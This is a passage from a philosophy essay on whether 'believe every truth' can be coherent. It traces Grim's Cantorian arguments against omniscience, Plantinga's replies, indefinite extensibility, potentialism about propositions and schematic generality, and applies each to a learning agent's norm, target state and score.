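Grim also applied the diagonal method directly to claims about all propositions. Suppose some proposition is about all propositions. Then we can pair the propositions it is about with all propositions, with none left over, for instance by pairing each with itself. Now consider every proposition *p* whose partner is not about *p*. There seems to be a proposition *q* that is about exactly these. Since the pairing leaves nothing out, *q* is the partner of some proposition *r*. But then *q* is about *r* if and only if *q* is not about *r*. So it seems that no proposition is about all propositions.

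Plantinga doubted that *q* exists, because it is hard to say what a general claim is about. "Every windy day is cold" might be about windy days only, or about all days, since it implies that each day is cold if it is windy. On the second reading, a claim that singles out certain propositions by a condition is about every proposition, so it can't serve as *q*. Grim replied that this reading leads to Russell's view that every proposition is about the whole universe. He also thought the argument could do without "about", since there would still be a proposition that exactly these propositions share some property.

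A separate objection is that Grim's conclusion, "no proposition is about all propositions", is itself about every proposition, so it appears to be an example of what it rules out. The sentence "no sentence has more than five words" has a similar fault. That sentence is false because it has seven words, whereas if Grim's conclusion were true, the proposition it expresses would not exist.

Plantinga considered several ways to restate the conclusion and found fault with each. For example, Grim can't object that the sentence "every proposition is true or not true" expresses a false proposition, because that proposition would still be about all propositions. He could say that the sentence expresses no proposition, but it is grammatical, and we understand it well enough to draw consequences from it. His objection would also be a claim about all propositions, namely that the sentence expresses none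 of them.

Plantinga then extended the objection to the premises. Any proof that no proposition is about all propositions needs at least one premise about all propositions, such as that every pairing of propositions has its diagonal proposition. If all the premises were true, the conclusion would follow, and that premise would not exist. But a premise that doesn't exist can't be true, so Plantinga concluded that no argument of this kind is sound.

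Grim admired this reasoning and agreed that he couldn't state his result as a general proposition. He suggested saying instead that the concept of a proposition about all propositions is incoherent, like that of a round square. Plantinga asked what "incoherent" could mean except that nothing could possibly fall under the concept, which is again a claim about every proposition.

Grim preferred to assert no general conclusion. If someone offers a proposition as being about all propositions, Grim can run the argument against it, and then against the next one offered. Plantinga replied that even these particular arguments rely on claims about all propositions, because they use a pairing that leaves out no proposition, and describing that pairing requires talking about every proposition.

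Grim wrote in 2000 that this was the part of his earlier work that gave him the "gravest second thoughts". He still defended the case-by-case method, which he now called a "logic bomb". He argued that someone who uses it does not have to believe its premises. The defender of omniscience believes in propositions about all propositions, and therefore ends up with the contradiction. He added that denying the diagonal would be a much better defence than complaining about the premises.

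Lembke has two replies to the logic bomb. The first is that if Grim won't deny that there is a totality of truths, he has given no reason to stop affirming that some being knows them all. This seems weak, because a person whose beliefs lead to a contradiction has a problem whatever the critic is prepared to assert. The second reply is better. The same method would work against "all existing things exist" or any equally general claim, and few people would give those up. When a method threatens claims that are nearly beyond doubt, it is reasonable to suspect one of its premises, and the diagonal premise is the obvious candidate. The dispute over the logic bomb therefore depends on the earlier clash of intuitions.

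Lembke also thinks the original argument about sets is self-defeating. The claim that there is no set of all truths is a claim about all sets, and standard set theory has no set of all sets. If quantifiers needed sets as domains, Grim's conclusion would not be true even if his argument worked. But this refutes his conclusion only when combined with that view of quantifiers. Someone who rejects the view, as Plantinga does, can say that no set contains all truths, just as mathematicians say that no set contains all sets.

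### Plural quantification

English also lets us talk about many things without referring to a collection of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification* (2004) contrasts "there is an apple on the table" with "there are some apples on the table". Logicians traditionally translated the plural sentence into singular terms, often as a claim about sets. Since the 1980s, many have been willing to follow George Boolos in treating the plural as basic. Instead of saying that something is a member of a set, a plural logician says that it is one of some things. On this approach, "the truths" refers to many propositions at once, without requiring an extra object that contains them.

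This removes the set, but Cantor's theorem also has a plural version. Bohn's *Composition as Identity and Plural Cantor's Theorem* states that any two or more things have more sub-pluralities than members. A sub-plurality is one or more of those things. The observer's three weather truths have seven sub-pluralities: each truth alone, each of the three pairs, and all three together. None is empty, because "some truths" must include at least one truth.

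Grim restates his argument in the plural. Given any truths, such as all those that some being knows, there are more truths about one or more of them than there are of them, so they can't be all the truths. *Problems with Omniscience*, his later handbook chapter, repeats this reply against several philosophers who had proposed treating truth as a "many" and not as a "one". The reply still requires different selections of truths to have different truths about them, which a coarse-grained theorist can deny, as Beall did for sets. One can also deny that every condition picks out some things, so that there might be no such things as the truths that meet the diagonal condition. Both options are open to dispute, so plural language doesn't settle the matter by itself.

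The norm doesn't need plural quantification, however. "For any proposition, believe it if and only if it is true" and "she believes every true proposition" both use only singular quantification. We need the plural only when we say something about truths jointly, such as that they are consistent with each other, or that the truths one person believes are more important than those another person believes.

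Catterson thinks we need to judge truths as a whole. His main example is a God who chooses which world to create based on features of the entire world, such as its harmony, that don't reduce to features of its parts. He compares this to scientists who choose between cosmological theories partly for their simplicity, which belongs to a theory as a whole. If such judgements extend to all truths, speaking of the truths one at a time isn't enough.

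Nicholas Rescher and Grim later proposed a type of collection that might fill this gap. In a "plenum", every sub-collection is matched with a different member of the plenum itself, which Cantor's theorem shows is impossible for sets. The plenum avoids contradiction because at least one of its sub-collections has indeterminate membership, so that it neither contains nor lacks its matching member. Grim says that allowing this would mean giving up the logical law that every proposition is either true or false, or the law that none is both, or perhaps the full generality of both laws. He thinks these changes are so drastic that it would be better to abandon the concept of omniscience.

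Catterson also points out that if the truths form a plenum, the claim that God knows every truth has no determinate truth value, even if God exists and knows everything that is determinately true. The consequences would be milder for a human or a machine, because an agent that misses even one determinate truth definitely falls short of the target. Success would be indeterminate only for an agent that believed all the determinate truths.

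### Truth as something we can't count

Grim compares the number of truths with the number of sets or properties of truths. Catterson objects that truths have no number, because "truth" is not a sortal, a concept that fixes what counts as one item. "Dog" is a sortal because half a dog is not a dog, but "water" is not, because half a cup of water is still water. We can measure water only after choosing a unit, such as the litre.

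Catterson takes this test from the logician Gottlob Frege and argues that the concept "proposition" fails it. He reasons that a proposition must represent reality, because it is true if it corresponds to reality. He thinks it must represent by resemblance, as a picture does, because it isn't made of words or physical marks. Every part of a perfectly detailed picture of a llama represents some part of the llama, and we can ask whether that part of the picture is accurate. If anything we can assess for accuracy in this way is a proposition, then every part of a proposition is a further proposition, and the concept sets no limit on how far we can divide it.

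An omniscient being would then know one representation of the entire world, accurate and complete in every detail. What we call separate truths would be portions of this representation. Catterson also considers a version in which separate truths exist only when some mind represents them, just as a block of marble contains no actual statues until somebody carves them. This version would not guarantee an actual truth for every set of truths, so Grim's argument would lack a premise it needs.

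This second version suits an agent that gains concepts. The observer could single out the truth about air pressure only after the barometer arrived. This version would also explain Treanor's difficulty with the encyclopedia and the pamphlet, since sentences would be no more a natural unit of truth than cups are of water.

But the comparison with pictures is hard to sustain for logically complex propositions. It isn't clear which part of a picture would represent that it is not raining, or that it is either raining or snowing. Catterson replies that the resemblance can be in logical form, and mentions the possible-worlds model, where "or" corresponds to combining two sets of worlds. But propositions in that model are countable, as Beall's reply to Grim requires.

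A thing can also be divided without end and still have a definite number of parts. Any stretch of the number line divides into shorter stretches without end, yet there are exactly as many stretches as real numbers. Catterson anticipates this worry and says that a concept like "water" can't divide its own instances without help from other concepts. He therefore relies heavily on the claim that the portions of the one great representation are not separate things. But anyone who thinks the observer can believe one truth while having no opinion about another already has a reason to treat them as separate.

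### What remains of the norm, the target state and the score

None of this literature discusses objectives for learning, so the consequences drawn here are inferences. The norm fares best. If Plantinga is right, "for any proposition" means what it seems to mean, and the norm has a clear meaning even though no set contains all the propositions it covers. If Grim is right, the norm fails as a single statement about all propositions, as do the laws of logic, but the observer can still ask whether any proposition she is considering is true. On Catterson's view, she would apply the norm to each representation she forms.

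Plantinga's defence also gives meaning to the claim that an agent believes every truth, which is needed to describe the target state. Whether any agent could be in that state is less certain. Plantinga accepts that there would be no set of the propositions God knows. This is harder to accept for a learner whose beliefs are separate states of a brain or a machine, because such states presumably form a set. If each state has one proposition as its content, then by standard set theory those propositions also form a set. Grim's original argument implies that this set would leave out some truth. The target would then be meaningful, but such a learner could not reach it, however large its memory.

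Even among outcomes that fall short of believing all truths, there might be no best one. Plantinga proposed defining omniscience as the maximal degree of knowledge, which avoids mentioning all propositions. Grim replied that if every degree of knowledge has a greater one, there is no maximum, and Plantinga agreed that this was possible. Learners would also have no maximum if, for every set of truths one learner could believe, another could believe all of those and more.

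Catterson's version of the target avoids counting truths, since the agent has to know only one enormous representation. But it does little to help rank the observer who knows only about the rain against the colleague who knows only about the cold, because Catterson doesn't say whose portion of the whole is larger.

These defences help the score least, because it still needs a set of terms to add. "Every truth" may be meaningful without supplying such a set. "The truths" refers to many things but gives no rule for totalling a value across them when they are too many to form a set. If Catterson is right, the problem is worse, because "it is raining and windy" could count as one term or two. Someone could still choose a unit for measuring truth, as we do for water, but the concept of truth wouldn't determine the choice, and a different unit could put a different agent ahead.

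## Indefinite extensibility: why any fixed collection of truths can be enlarged

Grim used the diagonal argument to argue that there is no set of all truths. The same argument can be used to find new truths. Given any set of truths, it yields a truth that the set leaves out, and adding that truth to the set allows the argument to be repeated. Philosophers call a concept "indefinitely extensible" if any definite collection of its instances yields a further instance in this way. For those who apply the idea to truth, every definite collection of truths is incomplete, so incompleteness is not a sign of a mistake.

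### From Russell's paradoxes to an extension function

The idea began as a diagnosis of the paradoxes of set theory. Wright (2019), in *How did the serpent of inconsistency enter Frege's paradise?*, quotes a 1907 paper in which Bertrand Russell called some classes "self-reproductive", meaning that we can use any collection of their members to define a new member. The class of sets is an example. Given any set of sets, we can form the set of those members that do not contain themselves. This new set can't be one of the sets we started with, because it would then contain itself if and only if it didn't.

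Michael Dummett, who introduced the term "indefinitely extensible", gave a similar definition in 1993. A concept is indefinitely extensible if, whenever we have a definite conception of a totality of things that fall under it, we can use that totality to describe a larger one whose members also fall under it. Dummett thought that Gottlob Frege's system for arithmetic fell into contradiction because Frege did not suspect that such concepts existed. George Boolos replied that Frege deserved credit for not suspecting it.

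Boolos had some reason to be sceptical, because it is hard to say what "definite" means here. Wright points out that Dummett seems to mean "not indefinitely extensible", which makes the definition circular. Leaving the word out doesn't help, because "all the sets" would then count as a totality of sets, and there is no larger one. Considering only totalities that omit something doesn't help either, because every concept would then count as indefinitely extensible. Even "planet" would, since we can enlarge any collection of planets that omits one by adding the missing planet.

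Wright's solution, which builds on his 2006 work with Stewart Shapiro, is to replace "definite" with a stated condition. Let *P* be a concept, and let Π be a condition that a collection of *P*s may or may not meet. *P* is indefinitely extensible relative to Π if there is an extension function *F* such that, for every collection *Q* of *P*s that meets Π:

1. *F*(*Q*) is a *P*.
2. *F*(*Q*) is not in *Q*.
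3. The collection that results from adding *F*(*Q*) to *Q* also meets Π.

The third requirement allows us to apply *F* again. Three of Wright's examples are:

| Concept | Condition on the collection | What the extension function gives |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number | It is finite | The number after its largest member |
| Truth of arithmetic | A computer program could list its members | A true sentence that they do not prove, by Gödel's theorem |
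| Set | It forms a set | The set of its members that do not contain themselves |

The three processes differ in how long they can continue. If we start with {0} and keep adding the next number, the collection stays finite for any finite number of steps. After infinitely many steps it contains every whole number, and the function doesn't apply to it because it is no longer finite. With the truths of arithmetic we can go on well beyond that point, but not forever, because there are only as many computer programs as there are whole numbers. With sets there is no limit. Mathematicians compare such processes using the ordinals, which continue the counting sequence past the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on without end. Wright calls a concept indefinitely extensible without qualification only if, for some condition, the process can continue through all the ordinals.

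The arithmetical example shows why this restriction matters. No program can list exactly the truths of arithmetic, yet in standard mathematics these truths form a set. So even when we can enlarge every collection of a particular kind, the things collected may still form a totality.

Wright admits that his definition still depends on a prior view of which processes are limitless. Someone who denies that any process could pass through infinitely many steps will say that adding whole numbers one by one is already limitless.

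### The extension function for truths

The function for truths comes from the Russell–Myhill paradox, which Russell published in 1903 and John Myhill reformulated in 1958. Russell considered propositions of the form "every member of *m* is true", where *m* is a class of propositions. The argument that rules out a set of all truths without using the power set adapts this paradox. It derived a contradiction from the supposition that *T* contained every truth. Without that supposition, much the same steps show how to enlarge any set of truths.

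Let *T* now be any set of truths, and assume again that different subsets of *T* give different propositions of this form. As before, let *R* contain each member of *T* that says of some subset that all its members are true, but does not itself belong to that subset. The new truth is *p*ᵣ, the proposition that every member of *R* is true. It is true because every member of *R* is in *T*, which contains only truths. It is not in *T*, because the earlier proof showed that if it were, two different subsets would share one proposition. Adding *p*ᵣ to *T* gives another set of truths, and we can repeat the procedure.

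Suppose *T* contains only the weather observer's three truths, that it is raining, that it is windy and that it is cold. None of them says that every member of some set is true, so *R* is empty. The first new truth is therefore that every member of the empty set is true, which holds because the empty set has no false members. The next steps are more interesting:

| Truths so far | *R* | New truth |
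|---|---|---|
| rain, wind, cold | { } | *a*: every member of { } is true |
| rain, wind, cold, *a* | {*a*} | *b*: every member of {*a*} is true |
| rain, wind, cold, *a*, *b* | {*a*, *b*} | *c*: every member of {*a*, *b*} is true |

After infinitely many steps, *R* contains all the new truths *a*, *b*, *c* and so on. The next truth is that all of those are true. Standard set theory lets us continue this way for every ordinal, because the truths gathered by any stage still form a set. Truth is therefore indefinitely extensible without qualification, by Wright's definition.

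This result assumes that different subsets give different propositions. On a coarse-grained view, *a* and *b* are the same proposition, because both are true whatever the world is like. The second step would then produce a truth already in the set.

In *Aboutness Paradox*, Sbardolini (2021) defends the assumption by appealing to what propositions are about. The proposition that 2 is greater than 0 is about 2, and the proposition that 3 is greater than 0 is about 3, so they are different propositions even though neither could be false. Similarly, propositions about different sets should be different.

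The new truths are dull. Anyone who understands *c* and accepts *a* and *b* can see at once that *c* is true, and few people would think an observer ignorant for never having considered it. So the construction doesn't show that an agent will always have something important left to learn. But the instruction to believe all truths covers dull ones too, so an agent that believed every truth in *T* and nothing else would still not satisfy it.

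### Whether the new truth existed all along

The construction shows that *p*ᵣ is outside *T*, but not whether *p*ᵣ existed before anyone carried out the construction. On one view, it did, and *T* was incomplete. Potentialists about propositions say instead that *T* may have contained every truth there was, but that there could be a further one.

Yu (2016), in *Fragmented Truth*, develops this answer in detail. He states the Russell–Myhill paradox as a conflict between three principles, using plural quantification so that no premise mentions sets:

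- **Association:** for any things, there is a proposition about exactly those things.
- **Grain:** propositions about different things are different.
- **Comprehension:** for any condition, there are some things that include everything that meets the condition and nothing else.

Coarse-grained theorists reject Grain. Walsh (2018), in *Predicativity, the Russell-Myhill Paradox, and Church's Intensional Logic*, instead restricts Comprehension and proves that the resulting system is consistent. He accepts that anyone who does this must explain why only some conditions determine a collection. Plantinga faced the same demand when he denied that the diagonal property exists.

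Yu replaces Association with the weaker principle that, for any things, there *could* be a proposition about exactly those things. The idea is that a proposition about some things depends on those things, so the things have to come first. This produces a hierarchy. The bottom level contains ordinary objects, such as the dog Fido, and perhaps some general propositions, such as that every puppy is cute. The next level adds propositions about those objects, such as that Fido is a dog. The level after that adds propositions about those propositions, such as that it is true that Fido is a dog. In the table above, *b* could not come before *a*, and *c* could not come before *b*.

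Yu's account avoids the paradox by introducing propositions in levels. At any level, consider the propositions that are about some propositions but are not among the ones they are about. If that level already had a proposition about exactly these, a contradiction would follow, but on Yu's account no such proposition exists until the next level. The new proposition is about the earlier ones only. It also meets the condition we used to pick them out, but this causes no contradiction because we picked only from propositions that existed at the earlier level.

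The word "could" is essential. If Yu had said that for any propositions *there is* another that is not among them, he would have contradicted Comprehension, by which there are some things that are all the propositions there are. He says instead that, however many propositions there are, there could be another. He makes the same claim about truths:

□∀*xx* (if all of *xx* are true, then ◇∃*x* (*x* is true and is not one of *xx*))

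Here *xx* stands for any things, □ means "however far the hierarchy continues", and ◇ means "the hierarchy can continue so that". To get from propositions to truths, Yu assumes only that some of the propositions that could exist would be true. One example is the proposition that certain other propositions are identical to themselves.

Sbardolini reaches a similar view by starting from sentences. He takes propositions to depend on language in some sense, and holds that synonymous sentences express the same proposition. He then distinguishes the propositions that a sentence can express from those available for us to refer to or quantify over. Suppose a domain *D* contains everything available so far. Sentences about the members of *D* can express propositions not in *D*. Adding these gives a larger domain, sentences about its members express further propositions, and so on.

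This view is "predicative": a proposition about all the members of a domain does not itself belong to that domain. Sbardolini uses it to explain a strange result that Arthur Prior proved. Suppose Epimenides believes that nothing he believes is true. If this belief were true, he would have a true belief, which would make it false. So it is false, and something he believes is true. In Prior's logic, it follows that Epimenides has a second, true belief, even though we know nothing about what else he believes. For Sbardolini, the proof fails because Epimenides' belief is not one of the propositions it is about.

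The same distinction affects the goal of believing every truth. Suppose the observer believes every truth available at some stage. The proposition that she believes them all is about those truths and is not one of them. She can therefore meet the goal at that stage without believing that she has met it. If she then forms that belief, she has moved to a later stage, which has further truths.

### What kind of possibility this is

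Potentialists use "could" in a less familiar sense. Philosophers generally hold that mathematical sets exist in every possible world if they exist at all, so in the ordinary sense, any set that could exist does exist. Yu calls his own modality "logico-mathematical" to mark the difference. "Stages" are ordered by dependence rather than time, so *b* comes later than *a* only in the sense that it depends on *a*.

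Weaver (2011), in *Kinds of Concepts*, objects to similar language about sets. He doubts that mathematicians' common talk of forming sets in stages can be literally true. He asks whether a set exists before it is formed, and whether someone could form it twice. If nobody knows what forming a set involves, it doesn't help to say that the set of all sets can't be formed.

Yu describes two attempts to explain the modality. Kit Fine explains it through postulation, on which new objects become available when we postulate them. Øystein Linnebo explains it through individuation, on which we use objects we already have to give clear identity conditions for new ones. For example, once we have some objects, we can individuate the set of exactly those objects. Yu is inclined to leave the modality unexplained. He says we understand it well enough from the principles that govern it, just as we understand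 ordinary possibility partly through principles like "whatever is actual is possible". This comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because people have many uses for ordinary possibility outside philosophy, while the principles for this modality come largely from the theory it is supposed to support.

The modality also differs from an agent's learning in its logic. In Sbardolini's system, a proposition remains available once introduced, and any two ways of continuing have a common continuation. Real agents can forget, and two agents may learn different things without ever coming to share what they know.

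The observer's barometer gives her many new propositions, but they are about the air, just as her old ones were about the weather. In Yu's hierarchy, the proposition that the pressure is falling belongs near the bottom, whether or not she can understand it. She moves to a higher level when she thinks about her own truths, for instance by considering whether every member of {*a*, *b*} is true, which requires no new instrument.

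Yu suggests that a community's place in the hierarchy depends on its linguistic, and perhaps its conceptual, resources. A community that can talk only about objects other than propositions and sets is at a low level, and one that can also talk about propositions is at a higher level. A community could therefore change levels by learning a new way to talk. But when Yu says that there could be a further truth, he is not predicting that anyone will learn it.

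### Whether "every truth" can cover them all

Absolutists about generality think that quantifiers can range over absolutely everything, while relativists think that any domain of quantification leaves something out. Extensibility alone does not settle the dispute. Wright shows that an indefinitely extensible concept leads to contradiction only if all its instances together meet the condition Π. If the truths do not form a set, the extension function does not apply to all of them at once, and no contradiction follows. An absolutist can therefore accept that every set of truths is incomplete and still use "every truth" to talk about all of them, as most mathematicians do with "every set".

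Absolutists can also point out that we often need unrestricted claims. *Two conceptions of absolute generality* (Florio and Jones 2023) quotes Timothy Williamson's example of a philosopher who says that everything is part of the natural world. The philosopher does not mean to allow for non-natural things outside the domain of the conversation. Similarly, someone who sets the goal of believing every truth would not be satisfied by an agent that believed every truth in some convenient domain.

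Relativists also have trouble stating their own view. Suppose a relativist says that every domain leaves something out. If "every domain" covers only some domains, the claim is too weak, because a domain it doesn't cover might leave nothing out. If it covers all domains, the relativist seems to use the kind of generality that relativism rules out. This is much like the objection that Grim's conclusion is self-defeating.

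Fine, Linnebo and James Studd have all developed modal theories that offer a reply. The relativist can say that any domain could be extended, without saying that anything already lies outside it. In set theory, Linnebo takes "every set" to mean "however far the sets continue, every set". Studd's version has a second modal operator, so it can describe earlier stages as well as later ones. Yu extends the approach to propositions, so that "Every proposition is either true or false" becomes "however far the hierarchy continues, every proposition is either true or false".

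Absolutists may suspect that "however far the sets continue, every set" is just another way of quantifying over all sets without restriction. Linnebo himself notes that the phrase obeys the same logical rules as an ordinary quantifier. He also says that set theorists view the whole process from outside rather than from a particular stage. An absolutist will ask what set theorists are talking about when they take this view, if not all the sets.

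Sbardolini's theory faces a similar difficulty. To show that it is consistent, he describes a model in a language in which he can talk about all the stages at once, which he cannot do in the language of the theory. He admits that this is "perhaps philosophically disturbing". The model is only meant to illustrate the theory, so the difficulty may not be fatal, but a potentialist would like to explain the view without relying on a stronger language.

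The potentialist's general claims still differ from ordinary ones. On Yu's account, we can say something about every proposition, however far the hierarchy continues, but there is no level at which some things are all the propositions there could ever be. An absolutist who accepts unrestricted Comprehension says that there are such things as all the propositions.

Yu also denies that potentialism restricts ordinary quantifiers. There could be talking donkeys, but someone who says no donkeys talk has not overlooked any. Likewise, "every proposition" may cover all the propositions there are, even if there could be more. A potentialist can therefore be an absolutist about what exists.

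The norm that an agent ought to believe a proposition if and only if it is true can apply however far the hierarchy continues. The target state is harder to preserve because there is no last level. An agent might believe every truth at one level and still not believe every truth there could be. Similarly, a score that sums over the truths at one level leaves out those that appear later.

### What "definite" adds

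Absolutists also object that talk of "definite" collections is too vague to support any conclusion about quantifiers. One possible reply is that the concept of truth is itself vague, so we keep replacing one rough version of it with a broader one. Weaver argues that indefinite extensibility does not require this kind of vagueness. He considers finitists, who accept individual whole numbers but not a completed infinite collection of them. Given any finite set of primes, a finitist can find a new one by multiplying them together, adding one and factorising the result. For example, 2, 3 and 5 give 31, which is itself prime. So for the finitist the primes are indefinitely extensible, even though it is not vague which numbers are prime.

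The example also makes Dummett's definition harder to apply, because anyone who uses it must already know what a definite conception of a totality requires. A finitist knows exactly what a prime number is, so Weaver asks what more is needed for a definite conception of the primes as a totality.

Weaver's own answer is that a concept must be "surveyable", meaning that we could in principle examine everything that falls under it, one thing at a time. Nobody could survey all sets, because after surveying some sets we could always form the set of those that do not contain themselves, which we would not yet have surveyed. The same is true of truths, at least if propositions are fine-grained, because for any set of truths an agent has surveyed, the extension function gives a truth outside that set, the corresponding *p*ᵣ. The agent may have a clear rule for telling whether any given proposition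 is true, but it still can't survey all truths.

This makes the issue easier to understand, but it depends heavily on what "in principle" means. Finitists allow only surveys with finitely many steps, others allow infinitely many, and Weaver leaves the choice open. Wright's definition avoids this problem by using a condition such as "forms a set". But it does not explain why some collections form sets and others do not, which is much of what people hoped the notion of definiteness would explain.

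### Two kinds of absolute generality

Florio and Jones argue that "absolutely everything" can mean two different things. A domain is *maximally inclusive* if no other domain contains everything in it and something else. It is *maximally strong* for a claim if it contains every potential counterexample to that claim, meaning everything that can meaningfully be called a counterexample.

Suppose it makes sense to say that physical things have a location, but not that numbers do. A domain of all physical things would then be maximally strong for "everything is located", but it would not be maximally inclusive, because we could add the numbers. It also would not be maximally strong for "everything is identical to itself", since it makes sense to say this of numbers too.

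Whether the two kinds of generality really differ depends on which predications make sense. Florio and Jones compare three versions of type theory, which arranges reality in levels, with objects at the bottom, then properties of objects, then properties of those properties, and so on:

- In strict type theory, a property applies meaningfully only to things one level below it. The two kinds of generality then coincide, and both are possible.
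- In cumulative type theory, a property applies meaningfully to everything at any lower level. A domain can contain all of those things, so maximally strong generality is possible. But there is always a higher level, and Florio and Jones find a strong case that no domain is maximally inclusive.
- In liberal type theory, a property applies meaningfully to everything at every level. A maximally strong domain would have to contain all of it, and a version of Russell's paradox rules this out, given standard assumptions.

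Tim Button and Rob Trueman object that a domain that is absolute only for a particular claim should not be called absolute. Florio and Jones reply that the claim itself is absolutely general, and that its relation to the domain merely explains why. They also argue that maximal strength is more useful than maximal inclusiveness, because leaving out a potential counterexample can weaken a claim, while adding things that couldn't be counterexamples does not strengthen it.

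The distinction helps somewhat with the claim "the observer believes every truth". Rocks and numbers are not potential counterexamples to this claim, so its domain need not include them. But it makes sense to say that the observer does not believe *p*ᵣ. If she has a single kind of belief that applies to every proposition, then for any set *T* of truths, the corresponding *p*ᵣ is a potential counterexample outside *T*. So no set of truths could be a maximally strong domain for the claim.

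We could avoid this by dividing belief into levels, so that beliefs of a given level can only meaningfully be about propositions below that level. "She believes every truth" could then be as strong as possible for each level of belief. But there would be a separate objective for each level, and no single objective covering them all. Yu finds the same drawback in Russell's own hierarchy of propositions, where "all propositions" always means all propositions up to some level.

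## Treating "every truth" as a rule instead of a list

Dividing belief into levels leaves an agent with a separate objective for each level. Another approach keeps a single objective but treats "every truth" as a rule instead of a list the agent has to get through. Some general claims are true because of the kind of thing they are about, whatever instances turn up later. If "believe every truth" can work the same way, it may not matter that no collection of truths is complete.

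### Instance-based and generic generality

In *Generality explained*, Linnebo (2021) asks what makes a general claim true. Suppose every one of his students was born on a Monday. This is a coincidence, so the only way to explain it is to go through the students one at a time and add that there are no others. Linnebo calls such an explanation "instance-based". But we can explain why every whale is a mammal without mentioning any particular whale, because being a mammal is part of what it is to be a whale. Linnebo calls this kind of explanation "generic".

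The distinction concerns what makes a claim true, not how anyone finds out. A biologist might discover that whales are mammals by examining dozens of whales, but the explanation would still be generic. "Every" also means the same thing in both claims. Some claims have both kinds of explanation, since we could in principle list all the whales there have ever been and note that each is a mammal.

Instance-based explanations of a general claim depend on the list of instances being complete. In Plantinga's example of three good-natured dogs, a fourth dog could have made the general claim false. A generic explanation holds however many instances there are. For example, every crimson ball is red because crimson is a shade of red.

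Linnebo makes this precise using states, which are parts or aspects of how the world is. A state *s* makes "everything is F" true if and only if, whenever we combine *s* with a state that contains some object, the combination makes it true that this object is F. The added state can include information about the object, but *s* has to guarantee that the object is F.

A generic explanation can therefore hold over a domain that is never complete. Linnebo describes several views on which some domains are like this, without endorsing them all. If the future is open, nothing yet settles which whales will exist. Aristotle thought that the whole numbers never all exist. "Every number has a successor" still holds of numbers that nobody has produced, because of what numbers and the successor operation are. Hilary Putnam held that what objects there are depends on our concepts, so a new concept could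 bring new objects with it. The weather observer's barometer similarly let her think about something new, although on most views the air pressure was there all along.

### When "all or some not" can fail

In classical logic, either everything is F or something is not F. Suppose every rainy day at the observer's station has been cold so far, by coincidence, and the future is open. Nothing makes it true that every rainy day, past or future, is cold, because a warm one may still come. But there has been no warm rainy day yet, so nothing makes it true that some rainy day is not cold. On Linnebo's account, a state makes an "either–or" claim true only by making one of its halves true. So nothing makes it true that either every rainy day is cold or some rainy day is not.

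Linnebo proves that intuitionistic logic, a weaker logic that does not assume "*p* or not *p*" for every *p*, remains valid in all such cases. Michael Dummett had claimed that indefinitely extensible domains require this logic, but Linnebo thinks nobody had properly defended the claim. Dummett also tied truth to proof. Linnebo's argument does not, so someone can accept it and still think that facts about the weather hold whether or not anyone could prove them.

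Potentialists don't have to give up classical logic. Linnebo and Shapiro (2019), in *Actual and Potential Infinity*, argue that it holds on one account of potential infinity but not on a stricter one. On the strict view, truths as well as objects arrive in stages, so every truth must hold because of what is available at some stage. Linnebo (2026), in *Strict potentialism in modal mirrors*, shows that even a strict potentialist can reason classically by adding an explicit operator for "it is determined that". The operator is then used to express indeterminacy. For example, it may be neither determined that every rainy day is cold nor determined that some rainy day is not.

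*The Logic of Potential Infinity* also disagrees with Dummett. It describes a model in which the whole numbers are potentially infinite on two different accounts of potential infinity, yet the model supports a logic much stronger than intuitionistic logic. So the lack of a complete domain does not settle which logic is correct. That also depends on what must make a general claim true.

Even for a strict potentialist, classical reasoning is safe within any fixed collection. Linnebo calls such collections "classical islands in an intuitionistic ocean". For example, before the barometer, the observer had 128 truths to believe. If it was settled for each truth whether she believed it, then either she believed all of them or there was at least one she didn't believe.

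If her beliefs form a set and propositions are fine-grained, the extension function gives a particular truth that she does not believe. This one counterexample is enough, in either logic, to show that she does not believe every truth there is.

### Schemas and the modal alternative

A schema is a sentence pattern with a blank, together with instructions for filling it. "*s* = *s*" is a schema if we may replace *s* with any name. The schema itself is neither true nor false, but each of its instances is one or the other.

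Accepting a schema normally means accepting that all its instances are true, which brings back the "all" that the schema was supposed to replace. *Open-Ended Generality* (Costantini, 2018) examines Shaughan Lavine's "full schemas", which are meant to avoid this. A full schema's range of instances "automatically expands as the language expands". Someone who accepts a full schema commits to each instance as it arises but makes no claim about all the instances together.

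In *A Theory of Particular Sets*, Levy (2019) develops a set theory that works similarly. He doubts that "everything" has a definite range, so the theory has no sentence meaning that everything is identical to itself. But it can prove "*x* = *x*", which is true whatever *x* stands for. Levy thinks such a theorem has no objective meaning of its own, although we would refuse to accept anything that violated it.

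Negation is awkward for schemas. Putting "not" in front of the schema "if *s* is true, the observer believes *s*" produces another schema. Accepting that schema means accepting that every sentence we put in place of *s* is true and that she does not believe it, when we only meant to say that she misses some truth.

Lavine solves this by introducing a name, *c*, for a possible counterexample. Writing F(*s*) for the original schema, he adds the axiom "F(*s*) or not F(*c*)" and uses "not F(*c*)" as the schema's negation. Costantini accepts that this works, but it creates a problem for strict potentialists, because the axiom amounts to saying that either everything is F or *c* is not F, which is the classical principle they doubt.

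Costantini's main objection is that schemas have no truth value. "Every ordinal has a successor" seems to be true, and we can explain why from the definition of an ordinal. Lavine assumes that a general truth needs a fixed domain, but "all bachelors are unmarried" is true because of what "bachelor" means, whichever bachelors we consider. Costantini therefore proposes a modal version:

□∀*x* (*x* is an ordinal → *x* has a successor)

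Here □ means roughly "however the domain expands". He treats this operator as basic. We can't define it by quantifying over all possible domains, because on this view there is no totality of domains. He admits that the explanation is circular but, much as Plantinga did, points out that the standard account of "every" is too.

The modal version has a truth value, and we can negate it in the usual way. It also keeps classical logic. By a theorem of Linnebo's, the same arguments remain valid if we replace each "every" with "necessarily every" and each "some" with "possibly some". The theorem requires the basic predicates to be stable, meaning that if a predicate applies to something at one stage, it still applies at later stages, and if it doesn't apply, it still doesn't later.

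"Is an ordinal" is stable, but "the observer believes" is not if the stages are times in her life, because she may later believe something she doesn't believe now. Adding a date fixes this, since whether she believes on 1 May that it is raining does not change as the domain expands. So Costantini's approach works better for describing her beliefs on a particular day than for describing how they develop.

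### The norm as a rule for whatever comes up

Under the norm, an agent should believe *p* if and only if *p* is true. Read as a full schema, the norm gives the observer an instruction for each proposition she considers. When she gets the barometer, the same rule, with the same wording, also covers whether the pressure is falling. A full schema has no truth value, but that is not a problem here because instructions usually aren't true or false.

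An agent can also follow a rule by a general method. With enough time and memory, a correctly programmed adding machine gives the right answer for any two whole numbers. We can explain this by its method of addition, without listing the sums it has already done. It is much less plausible that a learner could have a reliable method for every proposition, and Tarski's theorem limits what a learner can do with the truths of its own language.

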